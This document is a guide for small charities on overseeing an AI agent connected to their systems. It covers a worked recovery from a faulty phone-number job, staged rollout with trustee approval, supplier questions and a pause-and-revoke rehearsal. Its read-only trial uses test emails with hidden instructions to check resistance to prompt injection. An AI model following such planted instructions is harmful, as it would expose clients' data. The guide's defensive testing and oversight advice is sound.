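On Monday morning, a senior caseworker asks the agent to put clients' phone numbers into a standard format. She approves the plan, and the charity raises the agent's daily limit from 100 records to 150 for this job. A fault shifts the list by one row, so the agent saves the next client's number in each client's record. By Tuesday evening, it has changed 300 records. On Wednesday at nine, a caseworker phones a client and a stranger answers.

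Staff stop the agent and copy the log. They could then restore the whole database from Sunday night's backup. This would correct the phone numbers but lose the genuine edits staff have made to 200 records since Sunday, along with the 15 new clients they have added. Re-entering those 215 records at four minutes each would take more than 14 hours, assuming staff still had the details. The restore would also bring back a record that the charity deleted on Monday at a client's request.

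Instead, the office manager restores the backup to a separate area and uses it only for comparison. She also needs to separate the faulty job's changes from all others. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving every task an identifier that each system records, so that staff can reverse one task without undoing another agent's work. The charity's log already has task numbers, so she can list the 300 changes from this job. The database's version history shows each phone number as it was immediately before the agent changed it.

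She puts these in a spreadsheet beside the current numbers and the numbers in Sunday's backup.

| What the comparison finds | Records | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's number is still there, and the number before it matches the backup | 280 | Put the old number back |
| The agent's number is still there, but a caseworker had updated the old one after Sunday's backup | 12 | Put back the caseworker's number, not the one in the backup |
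| A caseworker has changed the number since the agent did | 8 | Leave it, and check it with the client |

The office manager can import 280 of the 300 phone numbers from the backup together. The other 20 need to be checked individually because the backup has outdated numbers for those clients. At five minutes each, the checks take 100 minutes. Only the phone number field changes, so all edits to appointments and case notes survive.

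Next, she compares all 300 live numbers with the spreadsheet, and caseworkers check 20 of them against clients' original emails or forms. They also need to find out who used the wrong numbers. If the charity texted nine appointment reminders to those numbers in the two days, correcting the records doesn't retrieve the texts, so caseworkers phone the nine clients, who may not know about their appointments. The director then decides whether the charity has to report the disclosures.

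### Working by hand while the agent is off

If staff can't manage without the agent, they will be tempted to restart it before they understand the fault. The charity should therefore know how much extra work a shutdown would give them. Suppose answering each of the 40 daily enquiries by hand takes six minutes, and checking the agent's draft takes two. A shutdown would then add 160 minutes of work a day, or 32 minutes for each of five caseworkers. They could probably keep that up for a week or two.

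Caseworkers should deal first with clients in danger and anyone with a legal deadline, then with appointments. Thank-you letters and reports can wait. The finance officer can enter the bills that are due and leave the rest in a folder.

Staff need their own working logins, reply templates and coding rules, stored where they can open them without the agent. They also need practice working without it, so the charity could switch the agent off for one morning each quarter and see what staff can no longer do. They might find, for example, that only the agent's instructions record which grant pays for the phone bill.

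While the agent is off, caseworkers should mark each enquiry they have answered. Otherwise, when the agent is switched back on, it may work through two days of email and draft second replies to 80 people.

### Restarting with less access

The agent should return to service with a new token, even if nobody has found evidence that the old one was stolen. For the first week it might only read and draft, and only for one caseworker's clients. If that gives it a fifth of its usual work, it will take about 80 actions a day, and someone can read every log entry in 80 minutes.

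Staff also have to deal with the agent's stored context. If they correct the phone numbers but leave the unfinished job in its memory, the agent may carry on from where it stopped. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this by restoring the agent's context and working environment to the same checkpoint, while keeping a record of what it had tried. A simpler option for the charity is to cancel the old task, clear the agent's memory and start a new conversation.

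The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so an organisation can go back to one that behaved well. A charity may not be able to choose an older model, but it can keep dated copies of its instructions, permissions and connector settings. If the fault began the day after someone edited the instructions, staff can restore the previous version and try the phone number job again on a masked copy of ten records.

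## What can a small nonprofit put in place, and in what order?

The example charity has 15 staff and no security team. Whoever sets up the agent will do it between other jobs, some volunteers have logins that nobody has reviewed for a year, and suppliers decide many of the settings. In December 2023, for example, the file storage company Dropbox turned on a "third-party AI" setting by default for paying users in an early test of its AI features, except in the UK, Canada and the EU. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) reports that using those features sent file contents to OpenAI, and that some users said they hadn't known they were in the test.

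With so little time, the charity should first make sure it can stop an agent and restore its own data. These two abilities help with almost any fault, including ones nobody predicted.

### AI use and AI policies

The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026 surveyed 807 UK charities, most of them small. It found that 79% use AI and 44% do nothing to manage its risks, according to Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026). Only 36% of small charities have an AI policy. ICAEW's *Bridging the gap* (2026) reports that 51% of charities of all sizes lack a formal AI policy and 46% have no trustee with digital expertise.

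Progress on AI policies may have stalled. The share of charities with one rose from 16% in 2024 to 48% in 2025 (Amar, 2026, *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down*) and was about the same in 2026. But the 2026 survey reached a more typical mix of charities, which could hide some improvement.

The gap between AI use and formal policy is wider in humanitarian work. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *The humanitarian sector's AI paradox* reports a 2025 survey of 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries, in which 93% had used AI tools and 22% worked under a formal policy. A follow-up survey of 1,729 people in January 2026 found 95% and 23%, according to the Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026). Only 13% of respondents in local organisations reported a policy, compared with 39% in UN agencies. The respondents chose to take part, so they may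 be keener on AI than their colleagues.

The best recent figures for the United States come from a survey of 917 nonprofit leaders and staff, some of them in other countries. The consultancy Bridgespan ran it with NTEN, a network for nonprofit technology. *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% had written guidance on safe AI use and 57% had not named a group to oversee AI. Nhando's starker figures, that 82% of nonprofits use AI and fewer than 10% have policies, come from two separate surveys, so they don't describe a single group of organisations (Dataconomy, *82 percent of nonprofits use AI almost none are regulating it*, 2025).

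A written policy doesn't limit what an agent can access, and many policies are older than the agents. In an interview with Ballam (2026) in *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*, Amar says she can spot policies "written in a panic after ChatGPT landed".

### How many have connected an agent?

Most of this AI use is writing, research and note-taking, which doesn't require access to an organisation's systems. Figures on agent use are scarce and hard to interpret.

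In the January 2026 humanitarian survey, 30% of respondents said they used AI agents. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* (Humanitarian Leadership Academy, 2026) describes the same 30% as users of "custom-built AI agents", which could include a chatbot with saved instructions and no access to any data or systems. Amar reports that 29% of the first 240 or so charities in the 2026 UK survey were "using or exploring" agents. That figure may be too high, because general AI use was 88% among those early respondents, compared with 79% in the final results.

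Dataconomy reports that 44% of the US nonprofits using AI applied it to financial tasks such as budgeting and payment automation. The survey counts these tasks together, although a budget forecast and an automatic payment carry very different risks. None of these figures shows how many nonprofits have given an agent access to a mailbox, client records or a bank account.

### Who decides

In England and Wales, a charity's trustees are responsible for the decision to connect an agent. A legal commentary on Mondaq applies three of their existing duties to AI: acting in the charity's best interests, managing its resources responsibly, and using reasonable care and skill. For the example charity, the first duty means considering the clients whose details the agent will read, as well as the staff whose time it saves. The second means taking the cost of the controls into account. The third means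 understanding the agent's access well enough to question it, though trustees don't need to know how the model works.

The Charity Commission has issued no formal guidance on AI, but its *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tells trustees to use AI responsibly and in a way that furthers their charity's purposes. Civil Society's *Regulator tells charities to consider having an internal artificial intelligence policy* (2024) reports that the regulator did not expect to produce specific new guidance and preferred trustees to apply the existing guidance. The more recent Mondaq commentary says this is still the position.

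Charity Times' *Charities should use AI with caution, regulator says* reports that the Commission also says trustees must not rely on AI to make the board's decisions. An agent could help format the paper that proposes connecting it to the organisation's systems, but a person should write the risk assessment.

The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* leaves each organisation to decide whether AI is right for it. Charities remain accountable for the AI they use in fundraising, including what outside companies produce for them, according to Mondaq's *Fundraising Regulator issues guidance for use of artificial intelligence in fundraising*. The regulator recommends a proportionate risk assessment, a published AI policy and a pilot before wider use. The example charity should do all three before its agent drafts letters to donors.

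Trustees can set limits on AI use without approving every setting. Alethea Hannemann, who runs the board training organisation Board.Dev, tells Wong and colleagues that a board should write down how much risk it will accept, name what the organisation won't do, and fund the capacity the plan requires. At the example charity, the trustees could approve any connection to client records or finance systems and any later increase in its access. The director could approve a search tool for published leaflets, and could reduce or remove any access without asking the trustees.

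Before the trustees approve a connection, they should see one page that contains:

- the task, and how long staff spend on it now;
- the simplest alternative, and why it isn't enough;
- everything the agent's token permits, including operations that nobody plans to use;
- the worst thing the agent could do, and whether staff could put it right by the next day;
- the most people or money affected before somebody notices;
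- the owner, the deputy and the weekly hours they need;
- the test results, including the failures;
- what would make the charity switch the agent off.

The entry for client records might read "up to 100 records a day for three days, so 300 people". A trustee with no digital expertise can understand that and object to it.

### Should the charity connect an agent at all?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest reducing or removing low-value work, which may be safer than automating it. For example, if clients keep emailing to ask for their appointment times, an online booking page could show them the times without an agent reading anyone's email. Automating such work may also be unfair to clients, because they bear much of the risk while staff get most of the saved time.

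Suppliers take a different view. Bonterra's *The AI Readiness Path* (2025) promotes an agent "designed to work within the tools nonprofits already use every day". This is marketing, but working inside existing tools has an advantage because a client database can check the agent's access, which an outside chatbot can't do. In finance, COSO's guidance allows agents to post routine matches within tested limits.

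Refusing to connect an agent also won't stop staff from using AI. Nhando describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who put names and risk assessments into ChatGPT while drafting a court report. The report contained inaccuracies that played down the risks to the child. Investigators found that the worker may have used ChatGPT in as many as 100 cases over a year. Nearly 900 staff in the worker's department had opened ChatGPT within six months, without training or guidance. An approved agent with a log might have reduced this kind of use, though staff could still have copied the agent's mistakes into a report.

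The benefit has to be large enough to justify the controls. The example charity receives 40 enquiries a day. Each takes six minutes to answer by hand but two to check as a draft, so drafting saves 13 hours 20 minutes a week. If the 40 daily actions that need approval would each take three minutes by hand and two to approve, letting the agent carry them out saves another 3 hours 20 minutes.

Letting the AI draft might require three hours of checks a week: 75 minutes to read log entries, 30 to compare sent emails with approvals, 30 to deal with alarms, and an average of 45 for quarterly tests. Letting it make changes might add 80 minutes a week for further alarms, planted errors and checks on suppliers. For comparison, a booking page and a set of standard answers might deal with ten enquiries a day.

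| Option | Saved each week | Spent on upkeep or controls | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking page and standard answers, no agent | 5 h | 30 min | 4 h 30 min |
| Agent drafts replies | 13 h 20 min | 3 h | 10 h 20 min |
| Agent drafts replies and carries out approved actions | 16 h 40 min | 4 h 20 min | 12 h 20 min |

Most of the time saved comes from drafting, which the agent can do without sending anything or changing records. Extending its permissions saves only two more hours a week.

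The charity should build the booking page whatever else it decides. An agent that drafts replies to the remaining 30 enquiries would then bring the net saving to 11 hours 30 minutes a week, including seven hours from the agent. At £150 a month, the agent's subscription costs about £5 for each hour it saves.

Even seven hours may be optimistic. Wong and colleagues describe Community Rebuilders, a Michigan housing charity that gave Microsoft's Copilot to about 60 staff for administrative tasks and drafting. The charity reports saving more than 15 hours a week in campaign season. At the same rate per person, 15 staff would save a little under four hours, barely more than the controls take. The 15-hour figure is the charity's own estimate and may not cover all its work.

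The time saved also depends on how carefully caseworkers check the drafts. If they take four minutes over each of the 30 drafts instead of two, the agent saves five hours a week before controls and two after them. If they take five, it uses more time than it saves. Careless checking makes the agent look more efficient, which is a reason to measure errors as well as time.

The example charity has a reasonable case for an agent that drafts, provided the trustees accept the exposure of the records the agent reads. The case for letting it make changes is much weaker. Wong and colleagues say that choosing not to use AI can also be responsible. A charity with fewer enquiries, or with records that would do more harm if exposed, could sensibly use the booking page without an agent.

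### A plan in four stages

Each stage has an owner, but the director decides when the next stage begins, so no owner approves her own project's progress. The trustees must also approve the third stage, when the agent first gets access to real client data.

| Stage | Owner | Test before it begins | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory, two weeks | Office manager | Staff know they won't be punished for what they declare | A connection that nobody can explain, which the office manager cuts off at once |
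| 2. Read-only trial on invented data, three weeks | Senior caseworker | Every remaining connection has an owner, and staff have tested the pause control and a restore | The agent reaches anything outside the sample, or an action is missing from the log |
| 3. Drafting, at least ten weeks | Senior caseworker | The agent passes the 100-email test below, and staff complete a rehearsal | The agent sends anything, a client's details reach the wrong person, or checking averages over four minutes |
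| 4. Limited changes, with a review every quarter | Fundraiser for donor records, senior caseworker for client records | Reviewers catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors, and the database can restore the old value | Any change without a required approval, or outside the permitted fields |

**Inventory.** The office manager can start with the mail system's administrator pages, which list the outside apps staff have connected, and then check the accounting package, browser add-ons and the bank's list of services with access to the account. Nhando recommends including free tools on staff devices and AI features inside existing products, which these lists may miss. Amar advises leaders to ask staff, on a "no-judgment basis", how they use AI, which makes honest answers more likely.

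The office manager enters each connection in the charity's register. If a connection has no owner, she notes its settings and removes it, so that she can restore it if something useful stops working. She also closes the accounts of volunteers who have left, gives the remaining volunteers their own logins, and stops staff from connecting new apps without an administrator's approval. These steps are worth taking even if the charity never buys an AI agent.

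**Read-only trial.** The senior caseworker writes 50 invented client records and 100 invented emails. Two of the clients are called Mrs Khan, and ten emails contain hidden instructions. The agent reads the sample and shows its answers on screen, with no access to the real mailbox or database. It passes if it follows none of the hidden instructions, never reveals one client's details to another, and gets the facts right in at least 90 answers.

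An agent that handles all 100 test emails correctly could still make serious errors in up to about 3% of its drafts, by the formula used earlier for log samples. At 150 enquiries a week, that could be four or five bad drafts. The test can show that an agent isn't ready, but it doesn't measure the risk that caseworkers will stop checking its drafts.

**Drafting.** The agent can start with the fundraiser's thank-you letters, which reveal less private information than client enquiries. After two weeks, it can begin drafting replies to clients. Caseworkers record how long each check takes and what they correct. Each week they also receive two drafts with planted errors, addressed to invented clients whose mailboxes belong to the charity, so a missed error never reaches an outsider.

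If caseworkers find no serious errors in 1,500 drafts, the true rate is probably below one in 500. That could still mean 15 serious errors in a year's 7,500 drafts, so a person still sends every reply.

**Limited changes.** At first, the agent may change only a donor's postcode, and the old postcode is kept. If that works for a month, the agent can also update a client's address after a caseworker approves. Adding one permission at a time makes it easier to identify the cause when errors increase. The agent never gets permission to release payments, approve suppliers or change its own access.

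If a supplier replaces the model or changes a default setting, the charity should take the agent back one stage and repeat the 100-email test. This takes a few hours and could find a fault before a client does.

### What to ask a supplier

Nhando points out that most existing supplier contracts predate AI and need terms to stop suppliers from training AI on client data. A salesperson may answer "yes" to almost any question about security, so the charity should ask to see each control working in a test account.

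| Question | Answer that should worry the charity |
|---|---|
| Which companies receive our data, and can any of them train AI on it? | The contract doesn't name them or rule out training |
| Will you warn us before you add an AI feature or change a default? | New features arrive switched on |
| Can the agent have its own account, limited to chosen records and operations? | It needs an administrator's login |
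| What happens to unfinished jobs when we press pause? | They run to the end |
| Does our plan include the log, and can we export it? | The log costs extra or disappears after a few weeks |
| Can you restore one record without replacing the whole database? | Only the supplier can restore anything, and only all of it |
| Whom do we phone on a Friday evening? | There is a web form |

The charity may have to accept one or two poor answers from a supplier because it can't negotiate like a large customer, but it can give the agent less access in response. For instance, if the supplier can't restore individual records, the agent can draft changes for staff to enter.

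### What common licences include

Microsoft and Google both offer nonprofits free or discounted office software, but the free plans leave out some useful controls. Microsoft's free plan has been Business Basic since July 2025, and Business Premium is available at a discount. Business Basic supports a second step at login and lets an administrator stop staff from approving outside apps. Business Premium adds rules that can block logins from an unknown device or country.

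Google's free nonprofit edition also includes two-step login and control over outside apps. Vault, which keeps and searches old email for investigations, requires a more expensive edition. Suppliers often change what each edition includes, so the office manager should check the current terms before the charity relies on a feature.

The charity should begin with separate logins, two-step login and restrictions on outside apps, which mainly take time to set up. It doesn't need to buy the expensive plan for everyone at once, but a fuller plan is worth considering before the agent reads client records. Bridgespan lists a tool for writing a nonprofit AI policy, a set of 28 technology questions for boards, and a catalogue of discounted software.

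### Rehearsing a failure in an hour

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing incident response plans and the teams that use them. The example charity can do this in an hour with a volunteer, the office manager, the senior caseworker, the director and a trustee who keeps time.

In this scenario, a partner organisation phones to say that an email from the charity had a list of 12 clients attached. The clients are invented, but earlier that day the trustee had the agent open their records and change one, so the log contains real entries to trace.

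| Minutes | What happens | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The volunteer takes the call and pauses the agent | She does it without help |
| 5–15 | The office manager cancels the agent's token and tries a harmless lookup from its account | The lookup fails |
| 15–30 | The director's phone is "off", so staff work down the call list | Someone with authority answers within 15 minutes |
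| 30–45 | The senior caseworker finds the affected clients and decides whom to warn first | She finds all 12 from the log, without asking the agent |
| 45–55 | The office manager restores the changed record | The old details return, and nothing else changes |
| 55–60 | The group lists what went wrong | Each problem has a name and a date beside it |

During the drill, staff should actually pause the agent and cancel its token, because a discussion won't reveal that the only administrator password is on somebody's phone. They should only simulate calls to the bank, the regulator and clients. Afterwards, the office manager issues a new token and checks that the agent has no more access than before.

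If the volunteer needs 12 minutes to find the pause control, the charity should move it somewhere more obvious and ask a different volunteer to find it the following week. The next quarter's rehearsal could use a false supplier invoice and take place on a day when the office manager is away.
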